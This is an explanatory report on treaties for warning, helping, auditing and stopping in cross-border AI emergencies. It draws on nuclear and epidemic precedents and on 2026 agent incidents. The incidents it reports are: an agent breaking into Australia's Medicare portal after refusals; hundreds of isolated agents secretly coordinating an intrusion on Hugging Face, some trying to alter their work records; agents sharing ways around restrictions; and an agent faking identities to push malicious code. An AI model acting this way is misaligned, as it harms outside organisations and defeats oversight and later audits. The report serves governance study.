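# International Rapid-Response Pacts and Joint Audits for AI Emergencies

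## What a rapid-response pact is, and what counts as an AI emergency

A rapid-response pact is an agreement that states make in advance about who warns, who helps, who investigates and who acts when an emergency crosses borders. Such agreements already exist for a few kinds of emergency. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires governments to tell other countries about a release of radiation that may reach them. The 2005 International Health Regulations require them to report even one case of smallpox to the World Health Organization (WHO). No agreement of comparable scope covers artificial intelligence (AI), although a company may develop an AI system in one country, run it on computers in a second and have users in a hundred more.

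A rapid-response pact for AI would have to define which events trigger it and what the parties must then do. The response is easier to picture than the triggers, because governments have some practice handling reactor accidents and epidemics.

### The five functions

A rapid-response pact has five functions: to warn, to declare, to help, to audit and to stop. Suppose that a cooling pump fails at a nuclear power station twenty kilometres from a border and radioactive steam escapes. The plant's government warns its neighbour and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and gives the time, the place and what it knows about the release. Officials declare an emergency, which prompts the neighbour to hand out iodine tablets and take milk off the shelves. The plant's country has too few radiation specialists, so it asks for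 help, and a third country flies in a team with instruments. Meanwhile, engineers stop the release by cooling the core and closing the leak. Months later, an international team audits the plant. It reads the control-room records, interviews the staff who were on shift and works out why the pump failed.

In this story, it is clear who should stop the reactor, because it stands in one place, its operators have the controls, and one government has authority over both. An AI system may run in several places, its operators may be unable to control it, and the system and its operators may fall under different governments.

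The developer is the company that trains an AI model. Training produces the model weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Much of that computing power belongs to cloud providers, companies that rent out machines in large data centres, often to customers abroad. An AI agent is a system that answers questions and also carries out tasks by running programs, visiting websites and sending messages, often without a person approving each step. Logs are computer records of events such as which program ran when and which address it contacted. After an AI incident, they take the place of the control-room records, and the developer, the cloud provider or the customer usually holds them.

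A "host state" has jurisdiction over the developer or over the computers on which the system runs, so one system may have two host states. The affected state, whose people, networks or institutions the system harms or may harm, may be a third. Sometimes nobody knows which state is the host. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. In that account, the agent's operator and underlying model remain unidentified.

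Governments' specialists for such cases are the AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems (Britain's is called the AI Security Institute). They are a weak counterpart to the IAEA or the WHO. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran a closed-door session in London in December 2025, and its record of the session, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, explains why. Governments designed the institutes to give technical support, and developers voluntarily let them see models before release, an arrangement that enforcement powers would undermine. Regulators that have such powers tend to lack the expertise to use them.

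*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. A government should be able to work out today who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model, such as access to the cloud provider and authority to order a shutdown. If the developer and the cloud provider are in different countries, the two governments need compatible answers.

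Mengesha and colleagues also tried to rate which government capabilities matter in which scenarios. When they counted only measures that decide the outcome, containing an already deployed system ranked first, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios. Mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent, though it led alongside joint international action under most other decision rules. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the numbers as tentative. Still, if these results are roughly right, a pact with excellent warning but no way to stop anything would be worth much less than four-fifths of a complete one.

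### Incident, emergency, crisis

The usual starting point for definitions is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a chain of events, in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use an AI system or from its malfunction. Four kinds of harm count:

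- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the law that protects fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for events involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so, including near misses. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong dose for a medicine, the mistake is an incident if the user takes that dose and falls ill, but a hazard if a pharmacist catches it first. In both cases the developer and perhaps a national regulator can deal with the matter without an international response.

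Other definitions set different boundaries, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that these boundaries affect what people monitor, report and investigate. The Future Society compares the OECD's definition with those in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of AI failures), the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53. Gomez and colleagues examined how far the two laws depend on confirmed harm.

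| Who defines it | Term | What it covers | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI incident | Harm of the four kinds above | No, they are hazards |
| AI Incident Database | AI incident | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment | No, with a partial exception for fundamental rights |
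| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Single episodes of severe harm, and a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls | Only the deception case |

A rapid-response pact is more useful if it defines an AI incident broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. If the definition covered only actual harm, countries might not be warned until people had already been hurt.

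An AI emergency is an incident that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds what one state can handle alone. Suppose an AI agent gets into a network that its operator never meant it to touch, as happened in several incidents in 2026, and that the network belongs to hospitals in another country. The hospitals' government can disconnect them, though this would disrupt their work, but it cannot switch off the agent. The operator's government could order the agent shut down, but it may not know that anything is wrong, so the response needs both governments. If the agent had reached only an idle test server and the developer had shut it down within an hour, the event would be an incident with a foreign victim but not an emergency, and an apology would probably be enough.

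Perset and Aranda define neither "emergency" nor "crisis". Their nearest term is "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. They adapted it from the definitions of disaster that the United Nations disaster-risk office and the Red Cross use. An emergency in a pact's sense also involves being overwhelmed, but it begins with the threat, before any disruption, and it must cross a border, while a disaster can be entirely local. The OECD would classify much of what a pact should cover as a "serious AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

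The Future Society treats crises as the most severe category. Gomez and colleagues credit an explainer that Nguyen wrote for the organisation in May 2025 with distinguishing incidents, emergencies and crises, and with making preparedness for crises a governance goal in its own right. The record of the London session associates crises with harm to a whole society, describing incidents that "cascade into severe, society-wide crises". An example would be a system that no operator can stop, with copies running in several countries while payment systems and power grids fail around it. An emergency can still end within days if the right two governments talk to each other, but a crisis continues even after the original fault ends because the damage has spread through society.

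That example also involves loss of control, a term that describes people's relationship to the system, while the other terms describe how bad things are. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Criminals who direct an AI system against a power grid may cause an emergency without any loss of control, since the system does what its users want. Conversely, a developer may lose control of an agent for an afternoon with no consequence worse than a large bill. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats loss of control as a matter of degree.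 However, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

Existing definitions differ on whether an "incident" includes deliberate misuse, as participants in the London session pointed out. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria for international escalation, for reasons that seem good. Responders can rarely establish intent in the first hours, so a government that had to prove an accident before asking for help would ask late. The health regulations also apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

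Some serious harms fit a rapid-response pact badly, however it is worded. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions", meaning that they are continuous and worldwide, with no starting point that could trigger a response. If they counted as a trigger, the pact would always be active. The proposed remedy is to monitor the rate of harm and respond when it changes abnormally. This is sensible, but until such a change occurs, the task belongs to regulators.

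### Where the idea comes from

Scientists called for agreements of this kind before governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Chinese and Western researchers. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. In its first statement, the Oxford statement of 31 October 2023, IDAIS (2023) recommended that governments require registration of models above a certain capability, track AI incidents and make independent audits compulsory for frontier developers. It also called for red lines that, if crossed, would require an AI system to be terminated immediately, "including all copies", and asked governments to cooperate to create and preserve the capacity to do this. Its only recommendation on general coordination between states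 was that the international community should work towards a process for it.

The third meeting, in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024, went further. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, with former heads of state joining for the later part. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the group says that each state should first set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks in its jurisdiction, and that these authorities should then develop a global contingency plan together. In the longer term, it says, states should build an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose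 global catastrophic risks.

The statement also asks the international community to "consider setting up" three processes, of which emergency preparedness agreements come first. Under them the national authorities would meet and commit themselves to four things:

- model registration and disclosures, so that authorities know which advanced models exist;
- incident reporting;
- tripwires, that is, warning conditions fixed before anything goes wrong;
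- contingency plans.

An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. Over time it could set verification standards, which states could enforce on one another, for instance by denying market access to those that don't comply.

The other two processes are a safety assurance framework and research into verification. Under the framework, developers would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that a system's design is safe, before they deploy models above specified capability thresholds. States should require regular testing and independent audits before deployment, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Governments and philanthropists should also fund research into methods that states could use to check the safety claims of developers and,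 potentially, of other states.

The Venice text covers the five functions unevenly. It provides for reporting but does not require a host state to notify an affected one. It sets tripwires but does not make anyone responsible for declaring that one has been triggered. Its audits take place before deployment, so an inquiry after an accident would have to come from the contingency plans, whose content the group left open. It provides for stopping a system through automated checks that shut a model down when someone runs it outside its intended setting, a milder approach than the Oxford statement's. It does not mention assistance to a state in trouble.

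Similar language has since appeared in official Chinese policy. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's call, at a Politburo study session in April 2025, for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", and mentions the Venice statement alongside it. Ya-Qin Zhang, who took part in IDAIS, has said that governments including China's use its statements as a reference. Zhang is not a neutral source, and the sequence of events alone does not prove that the statement influenced Chinese policy, but it does suggest that Beijing is willing to discuss emergency response.

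The Future Society's later work covers how countries respond internally once an emergency has been flagged. The 36 experts at the London session came from 12 countries and included staff of AI safety institutes and frontier companies. The record of their discussion, which does not claim consensus, describes response capacity as existing "on paper only". Many organisations have plans for AI incidents, but the plans are often untested and staff may never have trained on them, whereas aviation and nuclear operators must hold regular exercises. The recommendations include emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and defined leadership. Participants disagreed about how much governments should require before any harm occurs. Some favoured precaution because certain harms spread too fast and cannot be undone, while others called such requirements speculative and politically hard to sustain.

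The same disagreement hinders an international pact. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) explores how a crisis could lead to the global coordination that states have not yet achieved. Their institute, Chatham House, nevertheless sees an advantage in drafting before a crisis, when states can signal commitment without immediate spending and leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty to a later approval phase. A first text would probably come about this way, but this approach would also postpone the terms on which foreign inspectors may enter a data centre and on which one government may ask another to switch a system off.

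## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how governments learned of them

In 2026, AI agents got into computer systems that their developers and testers never meant them to access. These incidents are the first real events anyone can use to check what a rapid-response pact for AI would have to do. The best-documented case is an intrusion into an Australian government website. After Senator Fatima Payman asked for the related documents, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament on 23 November.

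### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI assigned an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent broke in, read public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

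The table shows how the news travelled. Most of the dates come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, compiled from the tabled papers. The date of the report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). All times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Some press reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

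| Date | What happened | Days since the breach | Who accounts for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 | OpenAI and Services Australia, since neither had noticed |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 | OpenAI (29 days) |
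| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 | Services Australia (35½ hours) |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 | Services Australia (4 days) |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 | The Australian government (4 days) |
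| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 | The Australian government (5 days) |

For most of the first 54 days, apparently nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs only after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Services Australia had also missed the intrusion, and Albanese wants investigators to find out why. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. The papers establish only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company may have known somewhat earlier and stayed silent for longer.

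OpenAI alone was responsible for the 29 days of silence. During that time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in San Francisco on 1 September, according to RTVI's Russian-language report *«Не принял отказ»*. Albanese says the government received no notification before 10 September, so Altman evidently did not raise the matter, whether or not he knew of it.

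When OpenAI did warn Services Australia, its email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email also explained that a model had already used the flaw to read files and write one of its own, but Services Australia treated it as a bug report. Its staff checked the inbox once a day, missed the email on the Thursday, found it on the Friday afternoon, and after the weekend began checking whether the flaw existed. A telephone call to the national cyber coordinator would probably have produced a faster answer.

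The warning took nine days to reach the institute that Australia had set up for this subject, even though Australia is a rich country with a cyber operations centre that works around the clock. OpenAI's delay was much longer, at 83 days, but a faster warning from OpenAI would not have shortened the nine days. The delay within Australia did no known harm because the agent had finished its task in June. Had the agent still been active in government networks, nine days would have been far too long.

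Australia also had to make public statements before it knew much about the incident. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that on 24 September Marles described the agent's contact with three other government websites as the sort of thing a member of the public might do. Later reports undercut that assurance. Within a week, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) listed two of the three, a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, among the bodies affected by the breaches. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Marles had also called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" and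 the incident "very serious", and both descriptions still seem fair.

Australia responded with a taskforce under the Prime Minister's department and a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. It is also examining whether anyone committed an offence, which is a difficult question because no person intended the break-in.

### OpenAI's explanation

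OpenAI apologised in a post dated 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman did not attend, and Pearlman (2026) noted his absence in the headline *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. According to Information Age, Kwon said the company had held back because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. He called the response "not good enough" and said "it is better to inform even with partial information". He added that a company should use all the right channels so that several parts of a government hear the news.

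The original policy had some merit. A developer that reviews billions of runs will turn up false alarms, and a government that receives too many will stop reading them. An early account may also be wrong about what the system did. But in this case, only Australia bore the risk of waiting. While OpenAI investigated, a government server stayed online with a flaw that an AI agent had already found, and the people who could have fixed it did not know about it. They did not need a full account to act. The portal's name and a description of the flaw would have been enough to start, and the email that finally arrived contained little more.

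OpenAI said in its September post that current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review. It has also cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned. If the monitoring works as described, it would remove most of the 54 days, but it would not shorten the 29, which came from a decision about when to report the activity. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which the Australian government is considering. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He said that if it did find such activity, it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

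### Hugging Face and the agents' message channels

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on it to 11–13 July, during a test of what OpenAI's agents could do in cyber operations. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and Smalley and Greig point out that OpenAI confirmed it five days later. Both companies are American, so they could deal with each other without going through a foreign government. Even so, Hugging Face's users knew about the break-in for several days without public confirmation of who was responsible.

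The research organisations METR and Redwood later investigated, and *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) draws on their findings. Simon works in security at Microsoft and previously studied how people communicate in disasters. By his account, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. More than fifty joined within a few hours of the first message. About 700 took part in the intrusion, which lasted several days, and one agent eventually assigned work to hundreds of others.

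Simon also covers an earlier case, which began in May. OpenAI agents doing web research with read-only permission wrote to a German-language programming wiki that had received about twenty edits in the previous ten years. They made around 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves, sharing answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. An outside group, the Nightingale Collective, reconstructed what had happened but could not determine whether the tasks were for training or evaluation.

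Simon argues that "message board" is the wrong name for what the agents used. When a disaster cuts off people's normal means of communication, they gather on whatever channel is left and improvise roles, rules and leadership. He finds the same pattern in the agents' records. He separates three questions that observers tend to confuse: whether such a group coordinates well, whether its shared assumptions are true, and whether it stays within its authorised bounds. The Hugging Face agents coordinated fairly well, but their messages show that they wrongly assumed an automated scorer would inspect the records of their work. The scorer existed but did not inspect those records. Some of the agents tried to alter them, and a small share of the detected attempts succeeded.

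It is unclear how far the comparison with human crowds holds. Simon worked from published accounts without the full transcripts, and the investigators warn that their automated tools may have overstated the coordination. He grants that agents with the same training could find the same channel without acting like a crowd. Some agents declined to join or challenged the others. Two of his facts matter for a pact whether or not the comparison holds. First, an affected state that saw hundreds of agents dividing up an intrusion could easily suspect a hostile government, and it could not guess the actual reason from outside. Second, the agents under investigation may have tried to change the logs on which any later inquiry depends.

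### Anthropic, the British institute and the hundred notices

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. According to the Anadolu Agency, the incidents came from misconfigured evaluations going back to April, so the earliest may have been more than three months old when disclosed. As of late September, Anthropic had not named the organisations, according to Smalley and Greig. The victims may well prefer this, since they have their own reasons to avoid publicity, but outsiders cannot tell which states were affected, or whether any government other than the American one had reason to take an interest.

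The fastest response came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing models built by other organisations. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff reviewed the agent's actions, declared a security incident, and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. Staff then found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

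In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. AISI contained the activity in an hour, but only after up to three days, starting on 25 July, in which nobody was watching closely enough. Some of the task prompts also wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, which probably pushed the agents towards illegitimate ones.

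AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, about the incident before publishing its account. The two then notified the users whom the agents had contacted, and AISI approached other affected parties. AISI was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. In its account, AISI does not mention any notice to another government or give the nationality of the people the agents targeted. If the maintainer lived in Brazil, for example, Brazil would have been the affected state, and both Britain and the United States would have been host states, Britain because of its computers and the United States because of the developers. A pact would need to settle whether Britain or the United States owed Brazil a warning.

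OpenAI has also been reviewing past data for security incidents involving its agents. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents, Information Age reported. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses some 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. In incidents already public, agents tried unsuccessfully to breach the US Department of Education's website and copied publicly accessible data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation.

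An organisation that receives a notice may tell its government late or not at all. Services Australia was part of a government, and the news still took nine days to reach the top of government. A private company has less reason to pass the message on, and may have commercial reasons not to. If thirty of the hundred organisations were in one country, each might regard its own case as a small oddity, and nobody in that country's government would see the pattern, because only OpenAI has the full list by default.

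### Attacks disclosed since October

In the main cases that governments disclosed in October and November, by contrast, people used AI tools to attack governments. The European Commission detected such an attack on 22 October and shut down several applications, most of which it had restored by 19 November. On 30 November, Canada announced that it had found unauthorised activity in its networks, including a breach of its export permit system, which the foreign ministry had discovered five days earlier. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled an attack that disrupted the welfare and pensions department. ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) covers all three cases and notes that Canada did not link its own to the others.

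Canada and the Commission were in almost the opposite position to Australia. They noticed the attacks themselves, within weeks at most, while they could still take systems offline, but they had no known counterpart to contact. Australia could telephone Altman once it knew, whereas Canada has not named its attackers and may not know which state to approach. A pact that relied on developers to report their own agents' misbehaviour would not have helped Canada. One that also connected governments under attack might at least have helped the three victims find out whether the same people had attacked them all.

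### Evidence, discretion and the missing agreement

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the developer held the records that could explain what happened, and usually it alone decided who would hear of it and when. Hugging Face could announce that it had been attacked, but establishing which agents had done what required OpenAI's records. The AISI case is an exception because a public body ran the test and so had the logs. That case also had the quickest response and one of the fullest accounts, but one well-run disclosure does not prove that governments are generally more forthcoming about their own mistakes.

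Leaving disclosure to discretion has made it slow and patchy. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, the ledger listed 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclosure. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully stated the root cause, and only 12 per cent stated the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject. Its ledger also omits undisclosed incidents, so the true typical delay may be longer. Australia's 97 days were somewhat worse than the median, but not extraordinary.

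No agreement between states governed any of this. OpenAI sent its email to a foreign agency's public inbox, and nothing obliged the United States, as the developer's host state, to ensure that Australia received a proper warning. On 21 September, two days after the news reached Albanese's office, Australia joined 21 other countries in a statement calling for global oversight of AI development. Coker describes it as a call for guardrails, which could not have given an official in Canberra a contact in Washington.

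By the definitions used here, the Medicare breach was an AI incident with an affected state. It fell well short of an emergency because it threatened no severe harm and Australia could repair the damage alone. The agents in AISI's tests did not try to break out of their isolated environment, and they stopped when staff ended the runs. No developer in these cases tried and failed to shut an agent down. The events are weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way, because the Medicare agent was an internal one with reduced safeguards and AISI had removed filters that the public versions have. They also did not test the harder functions of a pact, since no government had to ask another for specialists or for a system to be switched off. Australia needed a prompt message from abroad to the right person, but it waited 83 days and the message went to the wrong inbox.

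## The duty to warn other states

A duty to notify obliges a government that learns of a dangerous event to warn any other state the event may harm, either directly or through an international body. Suppose that an AI agent run from California finds a flaw in the control software of a Chilean water utility and uses it to break in. The developer reports this to a California regulator, the US government tells the Chilean government, and the utility closes the flaw. A month later, the developer publishes an account. The first step is a regulatory report and the last is a public disclosure; only the message to the Chilean government is a notification. Without it, Chile would stay exposed until the developer published, and would then learn of the flaw at the same time as criminals who might use it.

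No government owed Australia such a notification about the Medicare breach. For nuclear accidents and epidemics, governments do owe one another warnings.

### Nuclear accidents

Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in the five months after the Chernobyl disaster. They adopted it at a special session on 24–26 September 1986, and it entered into force on 27 October (IAEA, 1986). It needed only three states to take effect, and the first were Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway (United Nations, 1986). A notification treaty can therefore begin without the powers whose accidents people fear most, though it does little until they join.

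Article 1, in the text of the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers an accident if radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The accident must also involve something on a fixed list:

- any nuclear reactor, wherever it is;
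- fuel-cycle and radioactive waste facilities;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste;
- radioisotopes in medicine, farming, industry and research, and those that power objects in space.

The duty covers accidents at private companies under a state's jurisdiction or control as well as at the state's own plants. An AI pact would need the same rule, since companies run most of the systems it would cover. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but Article 3 allows states to give notice of other accidents if they wish, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would do so for accidents with weapons. A similar voluntary clause may be the most that governments would accept for military AI.

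When an accident qualifies, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that the release does or may physically affect. The treaty sets no deadline in hours, but it makes speed possible by splitting the message in two. The immediate notice need only give the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. The state must then "promptly" send details, including the facility, the cause and likely course of the accident, the make-up of the release, the weather that will carry it, monitoring results, and protective measures taken or planned.

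Most of these details have a counterpart in AI. A notice could name the model and version instead of the facility, the agent's tools and network access instead of the make-up of the release, and the addresses it contacted instead of radiation readings. The weather forecast has no counterpart, because nobody can yet predict where an agent will go next the way meteorologists predict a cloud's path.

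The state must send the data it has at the time and may report an "assumed" cause, so it may not wait for a fuller picture the way OpenAI did. The convention also requires each party to name a contact point that is continuously available, unlike Services Australia's tip-off inbox.

The convention does little to compel a state that doesn't report an accident. The state where the accident happened judges whether the release could matter to its neighbours. The IAEA passes on the warnings it receives, but it has no right under the treaty to demand an answer about an accident that nobody has reported. If consultation doesn't settle a dispute within a year, a party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other side opted out when it joined.

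### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations set deadlines for the duty to warn and give the World Health Organization (WHO) the right to question governments. National authorities must assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the assessment, which follows a set of questions in Annex 2, shows that the event may be an international emergency, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. A government therefore has about three days from when the report reaches national authorities. Local officials must report to higher authorities immediately, but the regulations set no deadline in hours for that step. After the first notice, the state must keep sending WHO laboratory results, case definitions and the numbers of cases and deaths.

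Articles 9 and 10 deal with governments that stay silent. WHO may use reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors or other governments, and must ask the state concerned to verify them. The state must give at least a first reply within 24 hours, along with whatever public health information it has. If it turns down WHO's offer to assess the event together, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger justifies it. But WHO must consult the state before acting on an unofficial report, which gives a reluctant government some room to stall.

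Article 9 also requires a government that finds signs of a danger from abroad, such as an imported case, to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Under a similar rule for AI, the government of each organisation that OpenAI notified would have to pass on what it had learned, which would bring the scattered notices together.

### Dangers without a treaty of their own

For other dangers, the nearest thing to a general rule is in the articles on preventing transboundary harm that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Article 17 requires the state where an emergency originates to notify any state likely to be affected "without delay", by the fastest means it has, and to provide all relevant information available. The article isn't limited to listed facilities, so it could in principle cover activities that nobody foresaw in 2001.

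The duty to warn in the International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm probably does not cover most AI incidents. The articles apply only to activities that risk significant harm "through their physical consequences". An agent that stopped the ventilators in a foreign hospital might be covered, but one that read a foreign ministry's files would not. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, and the UN General Assembly has only commended them to governments.

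A government might still owe a warning under customary law, which binds states without a treaty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it had not warned British warships about a minefield that it must have known was in its waters. A state that knew of a dangerous AI agent and stayed silent could face a similar argument. However, a ruling would come years after the emergency, too late to help officials decide whom to contact.

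### How the duty has performed

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. No treaty specifically obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, and the IAEA's 1985 guidelines on the subject were voluntary. On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. Staff first suspected their own plant. Once the plant had been ruled out and the wind studied, Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, where officials denied knowing of any accident. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television read a statement of a few sentences.

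By 2017 the convention had been in force for three decades and Russia was a party to it. In late September and early October of that year, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. The levels were far too low to harm anyone in Europe. A large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson pooled more than 1,300 measurements and concluded in 2019 that a major release had come from the southern Urals, probably from the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia's own weather service had measured raised levels near Mayak. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that the plant was responsible, and no state has acknowledged the release.

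Russia may not have broken the convention, which requires notice only if a release could affect safety in another country. Under the treaty, the state with the most reason to hide the release makes that judgement. An AI pact that required notice only of "significant" foreign effects would have the same weakness. Marles called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor, so under such a pact a host state could have decided in good faith not to report it.

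COVID-19 tested the stronger rules. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission issued internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and these leaked online. The next day, it posted a public bulletin about 27 cases. WHO's country office found the bulletin on the commission's website, and WHO's outbreak-monitoring staff found a report on ProMED, a mailing list for disease specialists. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the regulations' 24-hour deadline.

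Important facts about COVID-19 came out slowly. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of January 2020, but no genome was public until 11 January, when the virologist Zhang Yongzhen's team released one without official permission. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. On 13 January, Thailand reported a case in a traveller from Wuhan, and a week later Chinese officials publicly confirmed that the virus spread between people.

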